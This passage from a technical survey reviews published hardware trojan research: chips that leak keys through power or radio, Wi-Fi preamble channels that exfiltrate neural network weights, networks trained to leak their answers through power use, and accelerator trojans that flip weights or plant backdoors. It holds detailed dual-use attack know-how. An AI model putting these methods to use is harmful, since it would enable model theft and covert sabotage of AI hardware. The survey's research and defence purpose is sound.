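Each block of logic receives only two of the shares, so no block handles the complete secret. The proof also requires the shares to remain evenly distributed after each step, so the designers add the same correction terms to two of the output shares. The two copies cancel when the shares are combined, which leaves the encrypted text unchanged.

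The trojan makes the paths for one such correction term slower than the rest of the circuit. At a normal clock speed, both copies still arrive in time. At a higher speed, both arrive too late and the circuit continues without them. Since the copies would have cancelled anyway, the encrypted text is still correct, but the shares are no longer evenly distributed and the power use begins to depend on the secret. Ghandali and colleagues measured these ranges on two chips, with the upper limit of about 1 GHz only an estimate:

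| State of the circuit | 65 nm chip | 90 nm chip |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and protected | up to 33 MHz | up to 56 MHz |
| Unstable | 33 to 38 MHz | 56 to 61 MHz |
| Correct but leaking | 38 MHz to about 1 GHz | 61 MHz to about 1 GHz |
| Wrong results | above about 1 GHz | above about 1 GHz |

The unstable range helps hide the trojan. An engineer who gradually raised the clock speed would see errors and probably conclude that the chip had reached its limit. The attacker knows that the chip works again at a higher speed. Lowering the supply voltage has the same effect as raising the clock speed.

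In 50 million traces at 25 MHz, the 90 nm chip showed no leak of the kind that the proof rules out. At 85 MHz it showed a clear leak, and an attack with about 25 million traces recovered a four-bit piece of the key. The 65 nm chip showed no leak in 80 million traces at 25 MHz, but at 50 MHz the same type of attack succeeded with 40 million traces. These numbers are large but not prohibitive, because recording 25 million traces at 1,000 encryptions a second takes about seven hours.

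The experiment is strong evidence that the mechanism works on real silicon, but weaker evidence that it would escape notice. In principle, a foundry could slow the chosen paths by slightly altering existing transistors. The prototypes instead used extra delay gates, which enlarged the encryption circuit by slightly less than 0.4%. These gates were needed because the unaltered circuit could potentially run at gigahertz speeds, and the chips' input connections couldn't deliver such a fast clock. The trojan therefore lowered the highest reliable speed to 33 or 56 MHz, and a customer expecting anything near the original speed would surely notice. Ghandali and colleagues acknowledge these shortcomings and leave a stealthier ASIC version to future work.

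This trojan also doesn't fit neatly into the definitions. The leak is intentional, but the delay gates only disable the protection and transmit nothing themselves. The chip then leaks through an ordinary side channel. There is no secret code, so anyone who finds the right clock speed can use standard power analysis. It seems best to call this a hardware trojan that opens a side channel, and to reserve the term "trojan side channel" for circuits that encode the secret themselves.

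### Leaks that don't need a power probe

*HarTBleed*, a processor trojan designed by De and colleagues, sends data out through ordinary memory reads. In the classification from *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Design*, it would belong with the trojans that use only normal inputs and outputs. Its added circuit creates a covert channel but not a trojan side channel, because the chip's power use doesn't carry the secret.

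The trigger contains a tiny capacitor that gains some charge whenever a program accesses one particular cache address. After about 1,800 accesses, which take around 18 microseconds, the voltage is high enough to activate the payload. The payload then overwrites one entry in the processor's address table with a fixed value, and the attacker's next read through that entry returns secret data.

De and colleagues simulated the trigger across a range of temperatures and manufacturing variations and found that it needed between 68 and 22,028 accesses. They argue that even 68 is enough to escape testing, because a chip typically spends only two or three seconds on the tester and the tests don't access one address repeatedly. But a simple loop in everyday software can access the same cache address thousands of times. If a program set off the trojan by accident, it might receive the wrong data and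 crash.

The attack worked, though only in simulation. Its main advantage over a power-based leak is speed. Leaking a standard 4-kilobyte page of memory (32,768 bits) through power would take about 30 seconds at the 1% signal level in the table above, while a program can read the same page in far less than a millisecond. But the attacker has to run a program on the infected machine. The trojan also needs a trigger, unlike the always-on designs of Lin and colleagues, because it changes the result of a memory read while it is active.

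If a chip has a radio transmitter, an attacker can also leak secrets through its signal. *Enabling unauthorized RF transmission below noise floor* (2015) describes a circuit that hides data such as encryption keys inside the chip's legitimate transmissions. It uses the same spread-spectrum method, and its encoder has only a handful of transistors. The attacker needs a receiver within range instead of a probe on the circuit board.

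### Distance and data rate

Most of these trojans require the attacker to get close to the chip. Ghandali and colleagues put their infected chip in a socket on a custom board and measured the current on its supply line. An attacker can sometimes measure electromagnetic radiation instead of connecting directly, as with the trojan that *CRESS* rates, but the probe usually still has to be near the chip. Getting that close is feasible with a stolen phone or a camera on a lamp post, but much less so with a server in a guarded data centre, unless the attacker works there.

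Capacitors on the circuit board weaken the signal further. They keep the supply voltage steady, but they also smooth out rapid changes in current, so a signal that changes with every clock cycle may hardly reach the probe. The trojan can hold each code value for several cycles, but this lowers the data rate.

Even with a better code, a signal at 1% of the noise can carry at most about one bit per 14,000 clock cycles, according to Shannon's formula for noisy channels. That is around six times faster than the simple method in the table. To exceed this limit, the attacker needs either less noise or a stronger signal, which is also easier for an evaluator to find. Becker's measurements suggest that a trojan could reduce the noise by transmitting only while the rest of the chip is idle, though the lower noise would also help an evaluator detect the signal.

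The many processing elements on a neural accelerator add to the noise. If the noise is ten times as strong as on a small encryption circuit and the leakage circuit stays the same, each bit takes 100 times as long to leak. The total time also depends on the amount of data. At a signal level of 1%, a 128-bit key takes about a tenth of a second, while the 19 million bits of weights in the small digit network would take almost five hours. At 0.1%, the weights would take about 20 days.

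## Leaking a network's weights and outputs from neural hardware

Power use is too slow a channel for leaking a network's weights unless the chip is less noisy. Leaking only the network's outputs takes much less data, since one label out of ten is about 3.3 bits.

### Hiding weights in Wi-Fi frames

Many small devices that run neural networks also have a radio. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) presents a trojan for chips that contain both an accelerator and a Wi-Fi transmitter. The trojan copies the weights from the accelerator's memory and hides them in the device's normal transmissions. Each frame, the unit in which Wi-Fi devices send data, carries one hidden byte. The attacker can record the frames from anywhere within Wi-Fi range, about 30 to 50 metres indoors, without ever touching the device.

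The attacker could be the company that designs the chip, the foundry, or somebody who pays one of them. They know the network's layout but not its weights, and they need the layout to work out which layer each received byte belongs to. The trojan doesn't depend on the network, so a foundry could insert it before the customer has chosen a network. It has no trigger, and after sending the last weight it starts again from the first.

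Every Wi-Fi frame begins with a preamble, a fixed signal that helps the receiver detect the frame and adjust to its timing, frequency and strength. The trojan alters a part of the preamble that consists of 12 tones at different frequencies, hiding one bit in each of eight tones. It weakens a tone by 15% to send a 1 and leaves it unchanged to send a 0. An ordinary receiver discards this part of the preamble after synchronising, but the attacker's receiver keeps it and compares the eight tones with the average strength of the other four, which the trojan never changes.

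A larger reduction would be easier for the attacker to read but would also disturb the ordinary receiver. Barbaza and colleagues found that the receiver had the same error rate as with a clean transmitter at reductions of up to 15%, but reception got worse at 20%.

The channel comes from an earlier paper, *Leaking Wireless ICs via Hardware Trojan-Infected Synchronization*, which hid sensitive information in the same preamble. The newer trojan stores 256 versions of the signal, one for each possible byte, and the transmitter looks up the right one. On an FPGA, the trojan increased the transmitter's logic by about 1%, from 35,751 to 36,104 units, without appreciably raising power use. The number of registers fell slightly, probably because the design software optimised the designs with and without the trojan differently. Block memory use stayed the same even though the trojan adds a table,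 so the software presumably built the table from ordinary logic.

### What the Wi-Fi experiment demonstrated

Barbaza and colleagues used two radio boards, one as the infected device and one as the eavesdropper. The infected board's FPGA was too small to hold an accelerator alongside the Wi-Fi circuits, so the weights came from outside the board. The experiment shows that the radio channel works on real hardware, but it doesn't test the connection from an accelerator's memory to the transmitter. The overhead figures also leave out that connection.

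By comparison, *Hardware Trojans In Wireless Cryptographic Ics* describes a manufactured chip with an AES encryption circuit, a radio transmitter and a trojan that leaks the key from the circuit to the transmitter. The chip contains the complete path from the secret to the antenna, but the secret is an encryption key rather than a network's weights or outputs.

The missing connection is probably not a serious obstacle for a network whose weights fit on the chip. At the experiment's fastest rate of 3,105 frames a second, a chip running at 100 MHz would have to fetch one extra byte about every 32,000 clock cycles, which would hardly slow the accelerator.

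Larger networks are harder to attack. Barbaza and colleagues argue that their attack works on any accelerator because all accelerators store their weights in on-chip memory, but a large network's weights stay in the DRAM and reach the chip in portions. The trojan would have to pick out bytes as they arrived and keep track of which portion they came from. The fixed schedule would help, since the portions arrive in the same order for every image, but the trojan would still need more circuitry than the experiment included.

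### How long one copy takes

Suppose a network has $N_w$ weights of $p$ bits each, and the trojan hides $B$ bytes in every frame. The number of frames needed to leak the whole network once is

$$N_f = \frac{N_w \times p}{8 \times B}$$

The time is this number of frames divided by the number sent per second. Barbaza and colleagues calculated the rate for a device that sends full-size frames without a break. Each frame takes 244 microseconds to send, and the compulsory pauses and the receiver's acknowledgement take another 78, for a total of 322 microseconds per frame, or about 3,105 frames a second.

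Four networks were leaked, one of them in two versions. LeNet-5 reads handwritten digits, MobileNetV3-Large sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, YOLO11n finds objects in pictures, and a spiking network recognises hand and arm gestures.

| Network | Bits per weight | Size in bytes | Time for one copy | Time for nine copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 8-bit version | 8 | 61,470 | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |
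| LeNet-5 | 32 | 246,824 | 79 seconds | 12 minutes |
| YOLO11n | 32 | 10,464,992 | 56 minutes | 8.4 hours |
| Gesture network | 32 | 16,954,240 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 13.7 hours |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 32 | 21,932,128 | 1 hour 58 minutes | 17.7 hours |

These times assume that the device has a lot of data to send. A full-size frame carries up to 1,500 bytes of ordinary data for every stolen byte, so the device uploads about 33 gigabytes while it leaks one copy of MobileNetV3-Large. A camera streaming video at 2 megabits a second in full-size frames would send only about 167 frames a second and take a day and a half to leak the model. Shorter frames would help the attacker because every frame has a preamble, no matter how little data follows it.

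### Errors and repeated copies

Noise corrupts some of the hidden bits. When the signal was 1,000 times as strong as the noise (30 decibels), Barbaza and colleagues measured fewer than one error in 100 million bits, and a single copy of each network was as accurate as the original. At 100 times (20 decibels), about the minimum for reliable fast Wi-Fi, roughly 7 bits in 10,000 were wrong. At that rate, one copy of MobileNetV3-Large contains about 123,000 wrong bits, and every stolen network except the 8-bit LeNet-5 lost much of its accuracy.

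A network's tolerance for errors depends heavily on how it stores its weights. The 8-bit LeNet-5 began to lose accuracy only above one error in 1,000 bits, while the 32-bit version began at one in 10,000. MobileNetV3-Large, which also has 32-bit weights, began to lose accuracy at less than one error in 10 million bits, or fewer than 18 wrong bits in the entire network.

The 32-bit weights are floating-point numbers, which store an exponent separately from the digits. If the highest bit of the exponent flips, a weight of 0.05 becomes about $1.7 \times 10^{37}$, and one such weight can ruin every calculation that uses it. In an 8-bit integer, the worst flip moves the weight by half of its range. An attacker could probably repair much of the damage by discarding implausibly large weights, since trained networks rarely contain them. If so, the floating-point networks are less fragile than they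 appear in the measurements.

Barbaza and colleagues instead had the eavesdropper collect several copies and take a majority vote on each bit. If a bit arrives wrong with probability $q$ and errors in different copies are independent, a vote among three copies goes wrong with probability

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 \approx 3q^2$$

For $q = 7 \times 10^{-4}$ this is about 1.5 in a million. The paper reports an error rate below 1 in 100,000 with three copies, which was enough for the 32-bit LeNet-5, and below 1 in 100 million with nine, which was enough for all the networks. If the errors were fully independent, five copies would reach that lower rate, so either the errors were partly related or nine copies leave a margin.

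The accuracy results for YOLO11n are weak evidence because the test used only eight pictures. The eavesdropper might also miss a frame, which would shift all the later bytes by one place. The sequence numbers in ordinary Wi-Fi frames should let the eavesdropper notice most gaps, and another copy would fill them.

### Small and large networks

A rate of 1,000 frames a second is easier to sustain than 3,105. With one hidden byte per frame and 8-bit weights, the frame formula gives the following times for one copy:

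| Number of weights | Time for one copy | Ordinary data sent in full-size frames |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 minute | 90 megabytes |
| 5 million | 83 minutes | 7.5 gigabytes |
| 7 billion | 81 days | 10.5 terabytes |
| 70 billion | 2.2 years | 105 terabytes |

An attacker in a parked car could copy a network with 5 million weights in an afternoon, or collect several copies over a few days if the device is often idle. Cameras use networks of this size to recognise objects, and household devices use them to recognise spoken commands. Small networks can still be valuable, because the owner may have spent far more on collecting the training data than on the chip.

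To steal a language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, the attacker has to stay within range for almost three months while the device transmits continuously. If reception is poor enough to require nine copies, the theft takes two years. The owner may well update the model during that time, and a mix of old and new weights would probably not work. If the weights were stored with 4 bits each, sending one copy would take half as long, about 40 days. A model with only a billion 4-bit weights would take about six days, which is feasible if the device stays in one place.

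An attacker may need to steal only part of a large model. Companies often adapt an openly available model by training a small set of additional weights, and an attacker who already has the open model needs only those. Leaking ten million 16-bit weights would take about five and a half hours. But the trojan would have to find them in memory, which a circuit that copies everything from the beginning can't do.

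Limits on outgoing data also protect large networks better than small ones. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends strictly limiting uploads from servers that run large language models to what legitimate users need. The Wi-Fi trojan adds no data to the traffic, but it needs a frame for every stolen byte, so an upload limit would slow it too. If a device could send only 10 gigabytes a day in full-size frames, the 7-billion-weight model would take almost three years to leak, while the 5-million-weight network would still take less than a day.

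A trojan in an accelerator for language models might be more useful to an attacker if it leaked what users write. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) includes trojans that target weights and intermediate data in its threat model for such accelerators, and it lists users' prompts among the secrets to protect. The paper assumes this threat but doesn't demonstrate it. At one byte per frame and 1,000 frames a second, a trojan that could tap the text itself would leak a page of 3,000 characters in three seconds.

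### Sending weights through the accelerator's outputs

An accelerator's own data connections are much faster than a hidden radio channel. Chen and colleagues designed a trojan that uses one of these connections in their hardware network for handwritten digits. After a particular input sequence and a countdown trigger it, the trojan attaches the network's weights and offsets to the results of the convolution module, which applies small filters to the image.

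The module alternates between two tasks. It first multiplies the image by the filter weights, then adds the offsets and rounds the results. The weights and offsets come from the same memory, so one added path from that memory to the output leaks the weights during the first task and the offsets during the second. The accelerator reads all its filter weights for every image, so processing a single image should expose them all.

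In a simulation with 5,000 images, the infected network and the clean one were each right 99.64% of the time. Chen and colleagues also fed the design random images for seven days without setting off the trojan. All the trojans in their paper, including several that corrupt the network's answers, increased area by an average of 0.4% and power by an average of 0.33%, and added no delay.

The trojan widens the module's output, adding bits that carry the secret values beside the normal results. This makes it easier to detect, because an engineer who compared the connections with the specification would see that the extra bits don't belong. Formal verification, which proves properties of a design mathematically, also found the leakage path. The attacker must also be able to read the extra bits, which is plausible for a company that supplies another part of the same chip but not for an outsider.

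Chen and colleagues suggest that a simple encoding could hide the weights within the existing output bits, but leave this to future work. Such an encoding would slow the leak considerably. If a trojan could replace only the lowest bit of each of ten output scores, it would send ten bits per image. Leaking the 8-bit LeNet-5's weights would then take about 49,000 images, or 27 minutes at 30 images a second. The labels would rarely change, because changing a score by one step matters only when the two highest scores are almost equal.

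### Reading analogue weights one at a time

Accelerators that compute inside analogue memory save the time and energy that conventional chips spend moving data between memory and processor, as Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues explain in *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026). Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance $G$, which determines how much current flows at a given voltage. The inputs arrive as voltages $V_i$ on the rows, and the currents in each column add up by themselves:

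$$I_j = \sum_i V_i\,G_{ij}$$

The total current $I_j$ is therefore the weighted sum for neuron $j$, and a converter turns it into a digital number.

*Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a trojan that suppresses every power signal except that of the weight the attacker wants to read, so the signals don't mix. The attacker buys a device with the infected chip and shows it an image containing a secret pattern of pixels, which triggers the trojan to divert current away from all but one converter. A second image activates only one row, so the sum reduces to a single term, $V_i G_{ij}$.

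The attacker can infer this current from the remaining converter's power use. The converter collects charge on a capacitor, fires a short pulse when the voltage reaches a threshold, and starts again. A larger current charges the capacitor faster, so the pulses come more often. Converters use over 80% of the power in such a system, which makes their pulses easier to detect. The attacker measures the pulse frequency and looks it up in a library of reference recordings to find the weight. Showing the first image again switches the trojan off.

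This method overcomes noise differently from spreading a weak signal over many clock cycles. The pulses come from the accelerator's normal circuits, and the trojan doesn't encode the weights. Like the trojan of Ghandali and colleagues, it exposes an ordinary side channel that the chip's design would otherwise hide.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation, because they had no access to a commercial chip of this type. Their network for handwritten digits had 400 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and ten outputs, for a total of 41,000 weights. It classified about 93% of digits correctly. They simulated four types of memory cell and converters with 8 to 256 steps, and included random noise from other circuits and variations between cells.

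The paper reports that the attack recovers over 90% of the weights. The rest produce too little current to make the converter fire, so the attacker sets them to the lowest value. With a type of ferroelectric memory cell and a coarse converter, however, the attack recovered only 64.1% of the weights, rising to 97.1% when the converter had two more bits of resolution. Recovered weights are approximate because the converter can't distinguish currents within the same step. Even so, with 32-step converters the copied network's accuracy was within 2.65% of the original's for all four types of memory.

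The simulation is less convincing evidence that the trojans would stay hidden. Wu and colleagues estimate that a trigger pattern of 50 to 75 bits would set off one of the trojans by accident about once in 1,000 test inputs. The odds would be negligible if the bits were random, so the estimate presumably reflects how similar pictures of digits are to one another. A test with 10,000 images would produce about ten accidental activations, and each would disable a converter until the same pattern appeared again. A tester might not notice the loss of one neuron, but the effects could accumulate.

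This attack also scales poorly, because the attacker has to isolate each weight. The test network requires about 41,000 measurements, and a network with 5 million weights would require 5 million. Wu and colleagues leave more complex networks to future work. The attacker also needs the device on a laboratory bench with an oscilloscope that takes at least 10 billion samples a second, whereas the Wi-Fi attack only requires a receiver nearby.

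### Training a network to reveal its answers

All the attacks so far steal something that belongs to the network's owner. The network's answers can be just as sensitive, for instance when it sorts medical images by disease. In *Trained to Leak*, Meyers, Hefenbrock and colleagues (2024) made a network reveal its answers through its power use by changing only how it was trained, without adding anything to the accelerator. An extended version of the experiments, first published in 2025, is included in the doctoral thesis *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026).

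The attacker trains the network and passes it on to the victim, who runs it on an FPGA. In the main scenario, the attacker is one of several customers sharing that FPGA. The attacker's circuits are connected to the victim's only through the power supply. They contain sensors that detect tiny changes in the supply voltage, so the attacker doesn't need a probe or physical access.

Normal training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Meyers adds three terms to it. In simplified notation, the training minimises

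$$L + \alpha_1 D_{\text{same}} - \alpha_2 D_{\text{different}} + \alpha_3\,(1 - R^2)$$

$L$ is the ordinary loss. $D_{\text{same}}$ measures how much the estimated power use varies between images with the same label, and $D_{\text{different}}$ measures how far apart the averages for different labels are. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the label that the layers' estimated power use explains. The constants $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ set the weight of each term. The finished network still classifies images, but each label has a more distinctive pattern of power use.

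The experiments used networks with 1-bit weights and activations, which make power use easy to estimate during training. Meyers ran them on two FPGA boards and trained a separate classifier to guess the network's answer from the sensor readings. For the results below, the accelerator processed each input ten times and the attacker averaged the readings.

| Network and task | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, trained to leak | Answers recovered, normal training | Answers recovered, trained to leak |
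|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 64 neurons per layer | 91% | 91% | 67% | 81% |
| Digits, 128 neurons per layer | 96% | 93% | 72% | 87% |
| Digits, 256 neurons per layer | 97% | 95% | 56% | 89% |
| Spoken commands | 88% | 87% | 71% | 80% |
| Small colour photographs | 82% | 78% | 42% | 75% |
| Blood cells | 92% | 91% | 73% | 87% |

The largest improvement was 33 percentage points, for the digit network with 256 neurons per layer and for the photographs. But the attack was already right 42% to 73% of the time on normally trained networks, compared with about 10% for random guessing. The malicious training strengthens this existing side channel and makes it reliable enough to use. With 100 readings of each input, recovery for the 256-neuron network rose to 96%, while the normally trained version stayed at 62%.

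Averaging requires the network to process the same or nearly the same input many times in a row. This is realistic for video, where successive frames look alike, but not for a single medical scan. Two readings were enough to recover at least 75% of the answers from four of the six networks. The attacker knew when each calculation began and ended, and had trained the classifier on labelled readings from the same two boards. An attacker who could train the classifier only on a different board might do worse.

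Replacing the weights would remove the leak, but ordinary retraining barely weakened it. After Meyers retrained the 256-neuron network on its original data for another 100 rounds, the attack still recovered 87% of the answers, down from 89%. Retraining that deliberately made the labels' power patterns more alike lowered the recovery rate only to 83%.

### Whether malicious weights can be a hardware trojan

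This attack is arguably a hardware trojan because somebody has deliberately and secretly made a chip's power use carry private data, which is also what the added circuits of Lin and colleagues do. The attack adds no circuit, but Ender and colleagues' trojan has no added gates either. Meyers also uses the word "trojan" in the conference poster *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, which uses the name "Side-Channel Trojan Injection".

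On an FPGA, the weights can be part of the configuration file. If secretly replacing that file counts as inserting a hardware trojan, it may seem arbitrary not to count a replacement that differs from the clean file only in its weights.

The main argument against calling this attack a hardware trojan is that the accelerator has not been tampered with. The circuit multiplies and adds as its designer intended, and would do so with any other weights. Meyers describes the attack as working "without modifying the hardware". *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) defines a hardware trojan as adding, deleting or modifying components to change what a circuit does, and contrasts it with software trojans. By that definition, a change in the training is a software trojan, even if its effects appear in the power supply.

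Replacing either the weights or the chip with a clean version shows which one the attack depends on. If the weights are malicious, loading normally trained weights onto the same chip removes the added leakage, while moving the malicious weights to a clean chip of the same design brings it back. *FINN-Tro* puts its malicious logic in the circuit, so only a clean circuit removes it. *HAMLOCK* needs both the altered weights and the altered chip, so replacing either one should stop the attack.

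This test also applies to the configuration file. Changing the logic in that file affects whatever network the chip runs. The weights are stored in the same file but aren't part of the logic, because they are data that an owner expects to change. FINN can even let the owner replace them while the accelerator is running.

The arguments against calling this attack a hardware trojan are stronger. The distinction matters in practice because even a perfect inspection of the chip for added or altered circuits would find nothing. Inspectors would need to examine the model and the people who trained it. The attack is best described as a trojan in the model that uses the hardware as a covert channel. It differs from a model backdoor because it needs no special mark in the input and isn't meant to cause wrong answers.

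Meyers also considers a version of the attack that does involve a hardware trojan. The device has a single user, the victim, and voltage sensors are already hidden in its chip. The malicious weights would still be part of the model.

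## Wrong answers from corrupted weights and activations

Some trojans change a neural network's weights and activations while the chip stores them, fetches them from memory or passes them to the next layer. The circuits that multiply and add still work properly, but they use the wrong numbers, so the network can give wrong answers.

### What one flipped bit does

In the usual format for signed 8-bit integers, the top bit counts as −128 and the other seven count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A weight of 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. With an activation of 10, the original weight contributes 50 to the neuron's sum and the altered one contributes −1,230, which lowers the sum by 1,280. Flipping the lowest bit instead changes the weight from 5 to 4 and lowers the sum by only 10.

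In general, if the flipped bit counts for $2^j$ and the activation is $x$, the sum shifts by $2^j \cdot |x|$. For a weight of 5 and an activation of 10:

| Flipped bit | New weight | New product | Shift in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top bit (−128) | −123 | −1,230 | −1,280 |
| 64 | 69 | 690 | +640 |
| 16 | 21 | 210 | +160 |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | −40 |
| Lowest bit (1) | 4 | 40 | −10 |

A shift of 1,280 matters more when a neuron has few inputs, because its sum is usually smaller. Suppose a typical product is about 200 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. With 1,200 inputs, the sum is typically around 200 × √1,200, or 6,900, in either direction, so one flip often changes little. With 16 inputs, the sum is typically only about 800, which is less than the shift from the same flip.

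The effect of an error also depends on the layer where it occurs. In the last layer, each sum is the score for one label. If a picture of a traffic sign scores 4,000 for "stop" and 3,000 for "right of way", a drop of 1,280 in the first score changes the answer from "stop" to "right of way". In the early layers of an image network, the accelerator applies the same small filter all over the picture, so one flipped filter weight causes an error at many positions.

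Many bit flips have no effect because zeros mask them. A zero activation makes the product zero whatever the weight, and ReLU turns any negative sum into zero. A flip that raises the sum is therefore more likely to have an effect than one that lowers it. For example, flipping the top bit of −5 (11111011) gives 123.

A trojan can also corrupt activations. In a fully connected network, a changed activation reaches every neuron in the next layer. It affects only the current input, whereas a changed weight can corrupt results for every input until the chip reloads the correct weight.

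### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a label that the attacker chose. Untargeted attacks are easier because the correct label's score only has to fall below one of the others, whereas a targeted attack must put the chosen label's score above all the others.

The attacker also chooses which inputs produce wrong answers. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) contrasts attacks that only reduce a network's accuracy with trojans that keep its normal accuracy on clean inputs and act only on malicious ones. The owner of a car that misread half of all traffic signs would soon take it to a workshop, but a car that misread only stop signs with a particular sticker could drive normally for years.

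*NeuroAttack*, the 2020 attack by Venceslai and colleagues, uses a trojan that flips bits in the weights when carefully computed noise in the input triggers it. The simulations included spiking networks, in which a neuron adds a weight to its running total each time a pulse arrives and fires when the total reaches a threshold. If a flip lowers that weight by 128, ten pulses leave the total 1,280 too low, and the neuron may not fire when it should.

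### Changing the outputs of neurons

Clements and Lao's *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) described one of the first trojans designed for neural hardware. It changes the outputs of selected neurons without changing the weights. The attacker works in the supply chain of a chip that contains a finished network, possibly with the weights wired permanently into the circuit. The attacker therefore knows the architecture and all the weights, but has no training or test data.

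The attacker picks a trigger image and runs it through the network up to the layer they want to alter. They then calculate how strongly each neuron in that layer affects each label's score. They change the output of the most influential neuron, recalculate, and continue with further neurons until the network gives the wrong label. Clements and Lao adapted this procedure from a method that fools networks by altering a few pixels of the input image. The finished trojan has to detect the trigger image from the values entering the chosen layer and substitute the calculated outputs.

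The experiments used seven-layer networks for MNIST digits and for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. With an ordinary-looking trigger image, the attack on the fifth layer needed the following changes on average:

| Network | Neurons in the layer | Changed for any wrong label | Changed for a chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,880 | 0.03%, or about 2 | 0.39%, or about 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 0.15%, or about 2 | 0.90%, or about 9 |

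The attacks worked on at least 99% of trigger images in these four cases. The paper's abstract gives 0.03% for misclassification as a specified label, but its results list this figure under the untargeted attack. Forcing a specified label took 13 times as many neurons.

These small numbers also depend on how much the trojan can change each neuron's output. The networks in the table used ReLU, which has no upper limit. Clements and Lao also tested networks with an activation function that keeps every output between −1 and 1. With random images as triggers, the trojan had to change about 89 neurons in the MNIST network's fifth layer to force a chosen label, compared with about five for ReLU. A real accelerator stores activations with a limited number of bits, so an attacker would probably need more neurons than the ReLU results suggest.

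The trojan never changed the network's answers on the ordinary test images. But a trojan that responds to a single image has little opportunity to affect others, so this result is impressive only if the trigger circuit is practical. Clements and Lao simulated the changed neurons in software and didn't build a circuit or measure its overhead. A circuit that compared thousands of incoming values with those of the trigger image could be far larger than the part that changes two neurons. The attacker could monitor only some of the values, but other images might then trigger the trojan by accident.

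*FeSHI*, the 2021 attack by Odetola's group, looks for rare activation values rather than an exact match. It targets a network whose layers run on several small devices. An attacker who controls one device may never see the input image but does see the activations that pass through it, and corrupting them affects every later layer.

### Corrupting data on its way to and from memory

A trojan in the memory controller can cause wrong answers even if the attacker knows nothing about the network's weights. *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) presents one that reduces accuracy, and a 2020 follow-up by Hu and colleagues adds a targeted attack. The attacker supplies the memory controller as third-party IP, and the rest of the system is clean.

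The trojan first has to find the input image, which makes up less than 1% of the data the accelerator reads from DRAM. Hu and colleagues use the fact that image networks usually end with a fully connected layer, which reads many weights but writes very few results. The first layer, in contrast, reads few weights and writes many activations. When the ratio of reads to writes suddenly falls by a factor of more than 2,000, the trojan detects that a new image is arriving and can then check it for the attacker's geometric pattern.

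In the untargeted attack, the trojan sets randomly chosen activations to zero as the accelerator writes them to DRAM. Zeroing 30% of them in the convolutional layers reduced the accuracy of ResNet-34, an image network, by 95% of its normal value. Each of these layers works on the damaged output of the one before, so the errors build up. In the fully connected layers, the loss of accuracy was almost proportional to the share of zeros, so an attacker could cause a smaller loss by zeroing fewer activations there. The weights remain intact, so the network works normally again when the payload switches off.

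The targeted attack replaces part of the input. Storing a complete picture of the desired object in the trojan, at 224 by 224 pixels, would take about 0.085 square millimetres of chip area, around 40 times as much as the trojan that Hu and colleagues eventually designed. Shrinking the picture to 32 by 32 pixels saved space, but the attack then almost never worked.

Hu and colleagues instead used an adversarial patch, a small pattern that an attacker computes to make many networks give an image a chosen label, whatever else the image shows. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels was so small that it produced the chosen label less than 2% of the time. The trojan therefore also sets a stretch of image data around the patch to zero, which leaves less of the original image for the network to process. This raised the success rate to over 80% on the four networks used to compute the patches, and to over 60%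 on four others. Each network had 1,000 possible labels, so chance can't explain these results.

The complete targeted trojan would take up 0.24% of the memory controller's area, and less than 0.001% of a chip the size of Google's first TPU, an accelerator for its data centres. Hu and colleagues estimated these figures with design software and simulated the effects on accuracy in PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, without making a chip.

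A trojan in the memory controller can't change activations that stay in the on-chip buffers, so the untargeted attack might fail on a small network whose activations fit there. The method for finding the image assumes convolutional layers followed by a fully connected one. The experiments did not include transformers, the networks behind today's language models, which have a different structure.

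### A trojan that waits for its network

In *Evil from Within* (2024), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues ran their attack on a commercial accelerator design. Their trojan creates a backdoor in the model by replacing a few weights inside the accelerator. In their example, a car's network reads a stop sign as "right of way" when the sign carries a chosen mark.

Which weights to replace, and with what, depends on the network, which the customer may not choose until years after manufacture. A trojan with fixed replacement weights would therefore be useless. Warnecke and colleagues instead propose a programmable trojan, which contains empty storage for the replacement weights and a circuit that can swap them in. The attack has four steps:

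1. Someone in the supply chain inserts the empty trojan before or during manufacture.
2. After the product goes on sale, the attacker extracts the network from a device and computes the backdoor.
3. The attacker loads the replacement weights into the trojan, perhaps through a remote update or during a visit to a workshop.
4. The accelerator uses the altered weights whenever it runs that network.

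An attacker could put the same trojan in every car of a certain model but arm it only in the cars of selected people. If the owner installs a new neural network, the attacker can compute a new backdoor. But the attacker has to gain access twice, first to the supply chain and later to the device. Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic for states and multinational corporations. Different people could carry out the two steps without needing to know the details of each other's work.

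Warnecke and colleagues also state that a targeted backdoor requires knowledge of the network. The adversarial patches of Hu and colleagues are a partial exception, since they often worked on networks that weren't used to compute them. However, their trojan visibly corrupts the image data inside the chip, while replacing weights leaves the image unchanged.

### Making the backdoor small enough

An accelerator has little spare storage for hiding a second copy of a network, so the attacker looks for a backdoored version that differs from the original in as few weights as possible.

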